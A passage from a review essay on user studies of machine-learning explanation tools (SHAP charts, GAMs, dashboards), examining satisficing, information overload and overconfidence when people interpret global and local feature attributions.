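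People without a tool could still get explanations if they asked. Their hints included code for listing global importances and for getting the raw numbers behind a dependence plot. On the question about predicting one person's outcome, the hint showed a chart that the tool groups saw automatically. The experiment therefore compares ready-made explanations with ones that people had to look up, calculate or draw. People without a tool read the documentation and wrote their own code far more often.

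### Stopping at an answer that seems good enough

Kaur and colleagues explain the result by bounded rationality, an idea that Herbert Simon developed in the 1950s. People have limited time, attention and information, so they can't compare every option and pick the best, and they settle for one that meets a standard they have set. Simon called this satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". It is often sensible, as when someone buying a kettle reads only two reviews.

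A developer might consider a model reasonable if its top features make sense. A bar chart with age and education at the top meets that standard within seconds. Without the chart, the developer would have to explore the data and might notice a strange number of 38-year-olds with high incomes.

The decision to stop can be written as a simple rule:

```
keep checking while
    chance of finding a mistake × value of correcting it  >  cost of checking
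```

A tidy chart makes the answer look right, so developers think a check is less likely to find a mistake. A chart also makes some checks easier, which should encourage people to check more. Whether charts make people more or less careful depends on which effect is stronger. In this experiment, people with charts finished sooner and made more mistakes.

Kaur and colleagues also draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1 thinking, which is fast and automatic, and System 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate. They suggest that a chart encourages System 1 thinking. But satisficing concerns when people stop, not how they think. A developer can reason slowly and still decide that another ten minutes of checking isn't worth it. The experiment measured time and self-reported effort, and neither shows which kind of thinking someone used. The dashboard users answered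 quickly but reported the most effort, whereas automatic thinking would feel effortless.

*Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reaches a similar idea through the work of Karl Weick, who studied how people in organizations make sense of events. Weick argued that plausibility takes precedence over accuracy because people need an account good enough to get on with their work. The paper applies this to models and proposes that people who have a plausible explanation won't look for the accurate one. This fits the survey participant in 2020 who explained the high predicted incomes of widowed people by inheritance. However, *Sensible AI* draws the claim from theory and illustrates it with invented scenarios.

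### Early stopping, misreading or low motivation?

Each question in the 2024 experiment had two correct options and three wrong ones, two of which were designed to be tempting. For example, one question showed a chart of a person's local scores and asked what the model had predicted. One correct option was that the model had predicted a high income because the positive scores outweighed the negative ones. The two tempting options were that it had predicted a low income, either because the person had never married or because the chart had a large negative bar for the model's constant.

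If people stop at the first answer that seems good enough, their extra mistakes should mostly be tempting ones. The counts and accuracy figures that Kaur and colleagues report imply the following split, in rounded percentages of all answers.

| Answer chosen | No tool | GAM charts | SHAP charts | Dashboards | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, from careful reading | 55 | 33 | 26 | 21 | 20 |
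| Correct, and easy to reach by a shortcut | 4 | 12 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong but tempting | 35 | 46 | 38 | 43 | 40 |
| Wrong and not tempting | 6 | 10 | 19 | 16 | 20 |

The GAM group fits the prediction fairly well. Its members chose tempting wrong answers 11 percentage points more often than people who had no tool, and other wrong answers only 4 points more often. The SHAP group doesn't fit, because its tempting mistakes rose by 3 points and its other mistakes by about 14. Someone who settles for a plausible answer shouldn't often choose an implausible one, so many of the SHAP group's extra mistakes look more like confusion or guessing.

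Kaur and colleagues treat a shift towards plausible answers, whether right or wrong, as a sign of satisficing. Between 55% and 65% of answers in each tool group were plausible, compared with 39% in the group without a tool. But three of the five options were plausible, so a person clicking at random would choose a plausible one 60% of the time. Random clicking would also get 40% of the answers right, close to the 41% to 44% that the tool groups scored. The shift is therefore weak evidence for satisficing in particular, though these figures don't prove that participants guessed, since people who know something can still score near chance when the wrong options are tempting.

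Misreading could also explain short times and wrong answers. In the 2020 survey, almost half the participants didn't understand what the scores in the charts were. A person who misreads a chart can reach a wrong answer quickly and see no reason to continue. Rewarding correct answers would be one way to tell misreading from carelessness, because it should reduce mistakes from stopping early but leave most mistakes from misunderstanding the scores.

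Kaur and colleagues gave every participant the same $25 gift card regardless of performance, so participants had little to gain from extra work and less at stake than a developer whose name is on the model. The researchers acknowledge that rewards might have improved performance, and cite a maze experiment in which Vasconcelos and others found less over-reliance on AI when they varied pay and the difficulty of the explanations.

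Low motivation alone can't explain the gap, because people without a tool got the same gift card and still did better. But different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group. The researchers added the hints because they feared that participants would abandon the harder setup. If the least motivated left anyway, those who stayed in the group without a tool would have been more careful to begin with.

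The experiment is good evidence that practitioners can answer questions less accurately when they are given ready-made charts than when they have to work to get them, but much weaker evidence about why. It is even weaker evidence about global rankings, because the accuracy score combines all five questions.

People without a tool were also less confident in their answers and rated the data and model as less suitable for real use. The charts may therefore have made people more confident while making them less accurate. The planned tests didn't cover confidence, though, so this comparison needs repeating.

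Across all 119 people, higher confidence went with slightly lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.25), whereas in the 2020 survey confident people were more accurate. The two results may be compatible, because the group without a tool was the most accurate and the least confident, which could by itself produce a negative correlation overall. Within each group, the more confident people might still have been more accurate, a reversal like the one in Robinson's census data.

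### When there is too much to take in

The dashboards did not solve the problem they were meant to solve. Their users were no more accurate than people with ordinary charts and spent no more time on the questions, but they reported more effort and asked for about twice as many hints. One What-If Tool user found it hard to get any insight from the tool because its colours, words and toggles were so burdensome. Some participants gave up on most of the features and used the tool only to confirm what they already thought, which Kaur and colleagues call "surviving". In terms of the stopping rule, people with ordinary charts stopped checking because they thought it was unnecessary to continue, while dashboard users stopped because continuing took too much effort.

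Older experiments show that extra detail can do harm even when it is accurate and fairly simple. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results.

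The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of five groups. One group had no model. The other four had a model that used either two features or eight. Participants in these groups saw either the weight the model gave each feature (a clear model) or only its output (a black box). The researchers chose the models and apartments so that all four groups got the same predictions. Any difference in behaviour among these four groups therefore had to come from how the model was presented.

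For each of 12 apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were odd, such as one with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model raised its price for extra bathrooms without accounting for the implausible combination, so its prediction was much too high, and a careful participant should have given a much lower estimate.

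As Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected, people who saw the clear model with two features were best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow its ordinary predictions significantly more closely, even though doing so would have helped. People with a clear model also corrected its big mistakes less than people with a black box did, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

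The second experiment repeated the first with prices scaled down to typical American levels, and the results were much the same. In the third, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and the harm from the clear model didn't appear. To explain the difference, the researchers suggested that people in the first two experiments might have stuck too closely to their guess of the model's prediction, or that the numbers on the screen might have distracted them from the odd apartment.

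The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step and showed some participants a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual. Among those who didn't see the message, people with a clear model again corrected its mistakes less. Sticking to a guess can't fully explain this, since nobody had made one. Distraction fits better, because the difference disappeared when the message directed people's attention to the unusual apartment.

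Another possible explanation is that seeing the formula reassured people, but the experiments found no significant sign that it made them follow the model's ordinary predictions more closely, as general reassurance should have. The message could still have worked by making people suspicious rather than attentive, and nobody recorded what participants were looking at. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say only that the harm was "seemingly due to information overload".

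A linear model's coefficients are a complete global explanation, and more faithful than any ranking of SHAP values, but they still didn't help people notice that a particular apartment was unusual. The experiments show that understanding how a model calculates its predictions and noticing when it is wrong are separate skills, and that a display can improve one while harming the other. The participants were members of the public judging one apartment price at a time, so a developer studying a whole model might not be distracted in the same way.

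### What extra length costs

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* reports milder results, although researchers often cite it as evidence of overload too. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people online to use sets of if-then rules about food or medicine for aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. The researchers varied the length of the rule sets from 2 to 10 lines and the number of new concepts to learn from 1 to 5.

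Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each new concept added about six. The longest rule set therefore took some 10 seconds longer than the shortest, and five concepts took more than 20 seconds longer than one. People also rated the longer and more complicated versions as harder. However, neither length nor the number of concepts had a statistically significant effect on accuracy after correction for the many tests. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, an earlier report from 2018, also found slower answers with little change in accuracy.

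Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think this is why the effects of complexity showed up in response time rather than accuracy. The rule sets were also short enough to read in full, unlike hundreds of dependence plots. More than half the people recruited don't appear in the results, mostly because they failed the practice questions, so those who remained were good at this kind of logic.

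Surprisingly, participants took 8 to 13 seconds longer to answer when a new concept had its own name and definition than when it was written out inside the rule each time. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. A ranked SHAP chart also relies on a term defined elsewhere, and every additional ranking introduces another statistic to learn. If new concepts also slow readers of these charts more than extra length does, four rankings by four statistics would be harder to read than one ranking with four times as many bars. Nobody seems to have tested this on feature rankings.

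### Between a short chart and a full one

A developer with the hospital model and its 2,185 features could look at one chart with ten bars or at 219 beeswarm charts. The bar chart is easy to read in full, but it leaves out almost everything. Few people would get through all the beeswarm charts, though they contain far more, and anyone who stopped at the third would miss a strange pattern on the 150th.

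In an experiment by Kaur and colleagues, the group without a tool gave the best answers. It reported more effort than people with ordinary charts and less than people with dashboards. They suggest that a moderate amount of effort may therefore be best. But the group without a tool also did different work, because it had to choose questions and find ways to answer them. The experiment doesn't show that a medium-sized chart, or one made slightly harder to read, would have the same benefit.

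The amount of information is also only part of the problem. Lage and colleagues' participants took longer with longer rules but stayed accurate, because the instructions asked for accuracy and the rules contained a definite answer to every question. Developers exploring a model have to decide for themselves what to look for and when they have seen enough, and a ranked chart can mislead them about both. In the apartment experiments, a message about what was unusual removed the harm without shortening the display, so a full display may be less of a problem when people know where to look.

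### Does expertise help?

In the 2024 experiment, prior experience didn't predict whether people settled for a plausible answer. Those who had spent more hours with interpretability tools were less likely to choose the wrong answer that looked most obvious in the chart, but experience explained only about 9% of the variation. The 2020 survey found that experienced people read the charts somewhat more accurately.

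Naqvi and colleagues watched people work, which gives a better idea of what experience changes. In their Titanic study, experts and novices thought aloud in sessions of about 68 minutes. Both groups spent about a third of the session on the SHAP plots, while novices spent 12% on the SHAP tutorial and experts about 9%.

Experts typically studied one plot of each kind and skimmed the rest. Many soon felt they understood enough and stopped consulting the plots, relying instead on intuition from their first impressions. This is also satisficing, but the experts accepted their own hypotheses as good enough, rather than the charts. Novices kept returning to the plots. One did so to confirm each answer, after noticing that some results contradicted intuition. As described earlier, novices did at least as well on the questions.

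Neither group was more careful in every respect. Novices rarely checked SHAP against anything else, and experts often didn't return to a plot that might have corrected them. Naqvi and colleagues describe this as over-use by novices and under-use by experts, and suggest that mixed teams could combine both groups' strengths. They didn't test this, since they observed people only one at a time.

Some of the experts' distrust came from not knowing what the scores meant. One wanted to know whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was a slope, which it isn't, and said it was hard to make decisions without seeing the calculation. This expert was right not to rely on a number whose meaning was unclear, but a short explanation would have been more useful than general suspicion.

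The expert and novice groups overlap in their test scores. The researchers planned to class people who scored at least 67% on a test of AI knowledge as experts and those who scored between 33% and 66% as novices, then adjusted the classification if someone's account of their experience didn't match. They describe such cases as rare, but they put eight of the 23 participants in a different group from the one their score indicated. Seven of the 11 novices had scored in the expert range, one of them with 94%, and one expert had scored 45%.

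In a first round of recruitment, 400 people did well on the test, but interviews showed that most knew much less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. Naqvi and colleagues discarded that round and recruited again through university newsletters, professional groups and personal contacts. Because the test scores had been unreliable, "expert" here means someone whose experience convinced the interviewers. This may be a better measure than the test, but it is harder for others to reproduce.

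There was also no group without SHAP, so the study can't show that the tool made anyone less careful. It does suggest that people can learn to read a crowded display. Novices who called the dense plots cluttered or confusing often misread them at first, but became more accurate over the session. They had about an hour, a tutorial and a researcher prompting them to think aloud, whereas the practitioners with tools in the 2024 experiment answered their questions in under five minutes.

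## Do people feel they understand more than they do?

In the 2024 notebook experiment by Kaur and colleagues, practitioners with ready-made charts were more confident in their answers but less accurate. Other researchers have asked people how well they understand a model as a whole, then tested them. Most participants in these studies did not build models, and most of the charts explained single predictions. The studies can show whether people tend to overrate what they learn from attributions, but not how much a developer would overrate what they learn from a ranked bar chart, because developers know more than most of these participants and a ranked bar chart leaves out more than an explanation of a single prediction. The closest evidence comes from an experiment that included a global importance chart and a study in which many participants already knew Shapley values.

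### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to think they can explain how something works until they have to do so. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* (2017), Waytz argues that most people would say they know how a refrigerator works, but few could explain it step by step.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. They taught participants to rate their understanding from 1 to 7, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. Next they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

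People rated their understanding lower after writing explanations than before. They overrated their knowledge of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence does not fully explain the illusion. Later studies found it in experts as well as novices, so developers have little reason to think they are immune. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) calls laypeople's explanations "remarkably coarse" and notes recent views that scientists may not be so different.

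*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) lists four reasons Rozenblit and Keil proposed for why people overestimate their understanding. People who can name the parts of a system assume they know how the parts work together. People also overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. They can't easily tell when an explanation of something complex is complete, and they rarely practise giving explanations.

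A ranked chart seems likely to lead people to mistake knowing the names of a model's features for understanding how the model works. It ranks the features but doesn't show how the model combines them. It also doesn't indicate what a complete explanation would contain, so a reader who knows that age ranks first may not notice that anything is missing.

People may also confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Similarly, a developer can know what a model predicts and how to run it without knowing how it uses age as an input. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also mistake a source's shallow explanation for a deep one.

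In three preregistered experiments reported in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), people who tried to explain one thing, such as a zipper, then reported knowing less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. A lower rating may therefore reflect a general feeling of ignorance, whereas researchers usually assume that ratings fall because writing an explanation exposes gaps in a person's knowledge of the thing explained. Meyers and colleagues also point out that people often give lower ratings the second time even if nothing has happened in between, so two of their experiments included a group that explained nothing.

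### Building a picture of a whole model from SHAP values

Chromik and colleagues adapted this procedure to a machine-learning model. Participants played private lenders on a loan website, where the model predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven features. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests. The colour of each cell showed the feature's SHAP value, with red for features that raised the predicted risk, blue for those that lowered it, and darker shades for larger effects. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points from the average of 32%. Participants could load other requests or invent a borrower and see the prediction. They had no global ranking, so they had to work out the model's general behaviour from individual cases.

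The researchers ran the study with 107 people online and 40 people from a university mailing list, who joined a video call with a moderator. Most people in both groups said they had no practical knowledge of AI. Participants rated their understanding on a scale from 1 to 7, with three points defined. A 1 meant knowing which features the model used and what it predicted, a 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant knowing the effect of each feature value and possible interactions. By this standard, someone who read a ranked chart perfectly and saw nothing else could justify a rating of about 4.

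| Average rating after each stage | Online (107 people) | Moderated (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | Not included |
| Exploring the SHAP values | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing an explanation of the model | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Answering eight test questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing their own test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |
| **Correct answers out of eight** | 2.66 | 2.85 |

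Six of the eight test questions described a borrower and asked which of five ranges the model's prediction would fall into. The other two asked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest predicted risk. Random guessing would get 1.86 of the eight right on average. Both groups did significantly better than chance but got about two-thirds wrong.

Among the online participants, the SHAP values raised self-ratings by 0.42 points. After seeing their test results, these participants rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanation. The SHAP values may still have improved their objective understanding, but the study can't show whether or by how much, because everyone saw the values before taking the test. Some of the initial rise in self-ratings could have come from spending more time with the model.

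Six of the moderated participants thought aloud as they worked. One soon decided that credit history matched the prediction regardless of anything else, then loaded more requests and found an exception. All six realized that features interacted, but they often overestimated or underestimated how much. Some remembered a simple rule, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and missed that another feature also affected the prediction. A global ranking would have shown these participants which features mattered most, but not the interactions that confused them.

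### Is a lower rating just sensible updating?

Someone who gets three of eight answers right should probably think less of their understanding, so the fall after the test results might be a reasonable response to new information rather than evidence of an illusion.

After seeing their results, 72 of the 107 online participants lowered their self-rating, and the average fell by a full point. Lowering a rating can be a reasonable response to the results and still show that the earlier rating was too high. If people had judged themselves accurately beforehand, they should have been pleasantly surprised about as often as they were disappointed, and the average should have barely moved.

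The difficulty of the test weakens this argument. An unexpectedly hard test would lower ratings even among people who had judged themselves fairly. In the two questions that compared borrowers, the borrowers differed only in features with medium or small average effects, so someone who had correctly learned the strongest patterns could have failed these questions.

A drop in people's ratings of their understanding before they see any results is better evidence of an illusion, because writing down what you know gives you no new information about the model. In the moderated group, the average rating dropped from 4.60 to 3.95 after people were asked to explain the model, and 19 of the 40 lowered their rating. The online group's drop from 4.75 to 4.61 was not statistically significant.

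Chromik and colleagues think the online participants put in too little effort to notice the gaps in their understanding. On average, the online participants explored the SHAP values for 3.8 minutes and spent 6.7 minutes on their explanations, compared with 9.8 and 10.9 minutes in the moderated group. This is plausible, but the researchers recruited the groups separately, so they may have differed in other ways. The moderator's presence could also have made people more modest. The online ratings hardly changed, which suggests that asking people for a second rating isn't enough to lower it much, at least when nobody is watching.

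Answering the test questions didn't lower the average rating in either group, although most answers were wrong. The online participants were also more confident in their answers than the moderated ones, despite getting slightly fewer right. It seems people could predict the model's output badly eight times in a row without noticing until they saw its actual predictions.

### Reading things into a chart that it doesn't show

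Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people recognize what an explanation leaves out. They recruited 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants saw explanations of models that predicted disease risk from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index. One explanation was a bar chart of global feature importance, with scores taken from the models' structure instead of SHAP values. Like a SHAP bar chart, it ranked the features without showing whether they raised or lowered predictions.

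For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For the bar chart, that statement could be that the model used all seven measurements and that glucose was the most important. The other statement was that increasing certain measurements, such as body mass index and insulin, would increase the predicted risk. The correct answer to that one was "cannot infer", because the bars didn't show whether a measurement raised or lowered the predicted risk.

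The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Xuan and colleagues report the figures for stated information. Most of the figures for unstated information are estimates implied by their statistical model.

| Explanation | Stated information | Unstated information |
|---|---|---|
| Map of predictions as two features vary | 85% | About 24% |
| Global feature importance | 68% | About 20% |
| Smallest change that would alter a prediction | 53% | 39% |
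| The model itself, as an equation or tree | 50% | About 27% |

Guessing at random among the three answers would be right a third of the time. People did much better than this when the importance chart contained the answer, and worse than this when it didn't. Yet their confidence did not differ significantly between the two questions about this chart, so they seem to have had little sense of what information it lacked.

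People who wrongly answered "true" or "false" to the unstated claim about the importance chart were also more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer". This is the study's most direct evidence of overconfidence about a global summary, but some people may have chosen "cannot infer" because they didn't know the answer, and reported low confidence for the same reason.

The format of the questions may have exaggerated the problem too. "Cannot infer" was correct for half of the eight statements, but people chose it less than twice on average, perhaps because they expected a quiz question to have a definite answer. They could also have answered from general knowledge rather than the chart. A higher body mass index increases the risk of diabetes, so a person might reasonably guess that the model had learned this. But a developer who reads a chart this way could miss a model that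 had learned the opposite.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also easier to misinterpret. The table only partly supports this. People did much better with the importance chart than with the model itself on stated information, but the gap on unstated information was small enough to be due to chance. The clearest difference was that people avoided unstated conclusions more often when they saw the smallest change that would alter a prediction. The statements also differed between explanations, and some may have been more tempting.

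Few of these participants resembled developers, but the data scientist at ING who thought the bars showed only positive effects made a similar mistake.

### Does understanding a model better make people trust it more?

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, found that better charts made people trust a biased model less. One might expect the opposite if charts gave people a false sense of understanding. The model used five features from the census income data, including sex, to recommend whether to approve a loan. In a test set, it approved loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

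In their first study, 438 people, most of them not experts, each saw one of six kinds of chart explaining seven of the model's recommendations. The charts included SHAP force plots, SHAP waterfall plots and LIME bar charts. Participants answered questions about what the model had recommended, which feature mattered most and which features pushed towards approval or rejection.

People's ratings of how well they understood the model were only weakly related to their test scores, with a correlation of 0.33, and accounted for only about 11% of the variation in scores. Asking people whether they understand a chart is therefore a poor way to find out who does. The true link could be stronger, because one of the three self-rating questions asked how likely people would be to use the chart to explain models to others, which isn't quite the same as understanding. A weak correlation also doesn't show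 that people overrated themselves on average.

People who understood the model better trusted it slightly less (a correlation of −0.28). The likely reason is that they were more aware of its bias. In the researchers' analysis, each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust:

```
link between comprehension and trust through perceived bias:  0.27 × (−2.35) = −0.63
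remaining link between comprehension and trust:               0.05 (not significant)
```

These figures are correlations, so Kaufman and colleagues ran three experiments in which they changed the charts or the model. They measured the effects in standard deviations.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit feature effects to a chart that only implied them | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
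| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Changing the chart's design to make bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The experiment with explicit feature effects shows that a clearer chart can reduce trust in a model that deserves less of it. People also trusted the fairer model more, so understanding didn't make them distrust every model. But the redesigned chart raised trust in a model that was still biased, partly by adding plots of alternative predictions. The extra information made the bias less noticeable.

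The results may not carry over to faults that are harder to recognize. Most people know that a lender shouldn't favour men, and some participants thought even the fairer model was discriminatory because its features included sex or age. Few would react as strongly to ages that had been filled in wrongly. Also, the charts explained individual decisions. A global ranking could show that a model relies on sex, but not which sex it favours.

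### More confident decisions, but not better ones

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) studied people whose knowledge was closer to that of developers. Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, but many knew a lot about machine learning and Shapley values. Several of the researchers work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. One of the five datasets contained real card payments, and the others covered credit, income and maternal health.

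Participants reviewed 3,735 cases in total, about 100 each. For each case, they saw a model's risk score. In most conditions, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest SHAP values, with short written reasons. In the comparison condition, they saw no explanation. They then decided whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong.

The researchers tested eight versions of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in missing features when calculating v(S). These include the interventional and observational versions, which they call "marginal" and "conditional". The table gives odds ratios compared with no explanation, so 1 means no difference. An odds ratio of 1.58 for confidence means the odds of a higher rating were 58% greater. If people felt strongly confident half the time without an explanation, they would feel that way about 61% of the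 time with one.

| How the version fills in missing features | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From similar cases (observational) | 0.99 | 1.58 |
| With values that would lead to a chosen prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 |
| With each feature's average | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| From cases with predictions in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 |
| With zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| From all cases, one feature at a time | 1.19 | 1.20 |
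| From all cases (interventional) | 0.76 | 1.11 |
| With random values from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 |

No version reliably improved accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues say in their summary that explanations "consistently" increased confidence, but in their results they name only the three versions at the top of the table. Those three increases remain statistically significant after a standard correction for testing eight versions, but the next largest, 1.30, does not. The interventional version, which most software uses, had no clear effect on confidence. The researchers compared each version with showing no explanation, so their results don't directly establish that the observational version raises confidence more than the interventional one.

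For the three versions at the top, the gap between confidence and accuracy probably widened, but the accuracy estimates are imprecise. If people are right 80% of the time without an explanation, the result for the observational version is compatible with an accuracy of about 73% to 85%, so the chart could have made them modestly more or less accurate.

Participants most often rated the explanation as clear when the software filled in missing features one at a time, but this didn't clearly make them more confident in their decisions. They were less confident with charts that concentrated the credit on a few features, though designers often assume such charts are easier to use.

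Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They infer this risk because people were more confident but not more accurate, and did not count how often people accepted a wrong risk score. The ratings measure confidence in a decision about one case, so they aren't direct evidence that people thought they understood the model. People may have felt more confident because the chart gave them reasons they could repeat.

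Even with the explanations, participants were much less confident about cases in which the model was uncertain. The professional analysts were about as accurate and confident as the others, but there were only five of them, too few to show whether professional experience protects people from misplaced confidence.

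## When do summary scores help?

The participants in Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study each read about 100 explanations, one case at a time. A developer who tried to learn the hospital model this way would have to read 147,000 explanations. At a minute each, that would take 2,450 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

Reading a sample is quicker, but it can also mislead. In the example of features A, B and C, a developer who looked at a random 20 of the 100 people would have an 80% chance of missing the one person with C. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that highlighting the important parts of single images gave people very limited help in predicting a network's output for new images.

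LIME's creators tried to choose the cases better with an algorithm that picks a small set of cases that together contain the features with the highest global importance. Van der Linden and colleagues report that people who saw these cases made better choices between models and features than people who saw random ones. But the algorithm uses a global importance score to pick the cases, so a developer who uses it still depends on a summary.

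### Finding a bias in housing data

In *A User Study on the Effect of Aggregating Explanations*, Krause, Perer and Bertini (2018) call local explanations "not human-scale" and test whether pooling them helps people find a bias in data. In this work-in-progress study, 100 participants compared two models that predicted whether a house's price would be high or low. One model had learned from biased data, in which larger houses tended to be cheaper. That model was more accurate, at 88.3% against 82.0%, so anyone who went by accuracy alone would prefer the wrong model.

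The researchers divided participants into four groups of 25. Two groups saw tables of individual houses, one with local explanations and one without. The other two saw histograms that pooled the houses, split the same way. The histograms showed how a feature's values differed between subsets, such as correct and incorrect predictions, and the features appeared in order of importance. Participants rated how much sense each model's predictions made and how much they trusted it, gave their reasons, and chose the model they preferred.

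Krause and colleagues conclude that pooled explanations helped people detect the bias significantly more than individual explanations did, and that individual explanations may have done harm. But the evidence is weak. They report p-values of 0.031 and 0.036 for detecting the bias, and 0.048 and 0.098 for trusting the less biased model. None of these would remain significant after a standard correction for four tests. Even in the best group, at most about half the people detected the bias.

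A quarter of those who found the bias didn't change their minds about which model to trust. One participant supposed that the data must be "more trustworthy than my common sense". Another found the biased model's results strange but noted that they matched the dataset. As with the ages set to 38, high accuracy was not good evidence that the model was sound.

The researchers chose a task in which people could find the bias with any of the four displays. They expect histograms to have a bigger advantage with larger datasets or more complex errors, and they leave open whether experts would respond differently.

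The histograms also contained far more information than a ranked bar chart. The ranking determined which feature people saw first, but the bias was visible in the feature values. The study therefore supports pooling cases and comparing subsets, rather than reducing each feature to one average.

### Lowering a text classifier's confidence

An experiment with text gives better evidence that a global summary can teach people something about a complex model. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) had 173 online workers study models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People classify about 60% of such reviews correctly, while BERT, a neural network for processing text, classified 89.8% correctly, so the workers had few ideas of their own about what the model might be using.

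For each review, participants guessed the model's prediction and then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence in that prediction. They could not change the experience the reviewer described. They saw the effect of each edit within seconds, and earned a bonus for every correct guess and every prediction they reversed. During training, most groups also saw explanations, which highlighted the words that influenced the prediction. After every two training reviews, participants completed a test review without explanations, to show what they had learned.

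One group saw local explanations of BERT from LIME, and another saw local explanations from integrated gradients, a method that adds up how sensitive the output is to each word along a path from a reference input to the actual review. For the global explanations, the researchers trained a linear model to imitate BERT's predictions on 13,700 other reviews. One group saw words highlighted according to the linear model's weights. Another saw the same highlighting plus a list of the 20 words that most strongly predicted each class.

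| Explanation during training | Drop in confidence, training (points) | Drop in confidence, test (points) | Predictions reversed, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| LIME | 10.2 | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 16.5 | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| Linear model's weights | 22.6 | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| Linear model's weights and word lists | 29.9 | 23.6 | 31.6% |

Integrated gradients helped while people could see them, but the benefit disappeared in the test. The group with word lists did much better than the group without explanations in both phases. The linear model's weights alone may have helped in the test, but the estimated benefit ranges from −0.7 to 10.7 points, so it could be due to chance.

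The word lists had an advantage over highlighting because they also suggested words to add, while highlighting marks only words already in the review. In the test, about 18% of participants' insertions contained a listed word. A linear model also gives a word the same weight in every review, which may make lessons from one review easier to apply to the next, though Arora and colleagues didn't test this separately.

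The linear model agreed with BERT on only 88.2% of the extra reviews, but people still learned more from it about how to influence BERT than from explanations calculated from BERT itself. An imperfect summary can be good enough for a particular job, though this one would mislead someone who applied it to the reviews on which the models disagree.

None of the explanations clearly improved people's guesses about BERT's predictions. Average accuracy was between 55.7% and 60.5% in every group, where chance is 50%. Arora and colleagues suggest that people may learn a few links between words and predictions without understanding how the model combines them. Someone who can use the word lists to influence the model could therefore wrongly believe that they can also predict it.

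The lists also showed direction by separating words that suggest a genuine review from words that suggest a fake one. People would learn from a chart of mean absolute scores that "family" matters, but not whether to add or delete it.

### Do richer charts beat plain bars?

If a summary helps by showing more than one number per feature, a chart that shows more about SHAP values might help too. Collaris and colleagues tested this for explanations of single predictions in two experiments on house prices, published in *Information Visualization* in April 2026. The experiments had 267 and 279 participants, all recruited online and with at least a bachelor's degree.

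Each participant saw two of three chart types, a bar chart, a waterfall plot or a force plot, and answered nine questions about each. Two questions asked which features were most important, four were about whether features raised or lowered the price, and three required adding contributions together. The researchers' statistical model for the first experiment implies roughly these success rates for a typical participant:

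| Type of question | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Direction | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Adding contributions | 49% | 56% | 40% |

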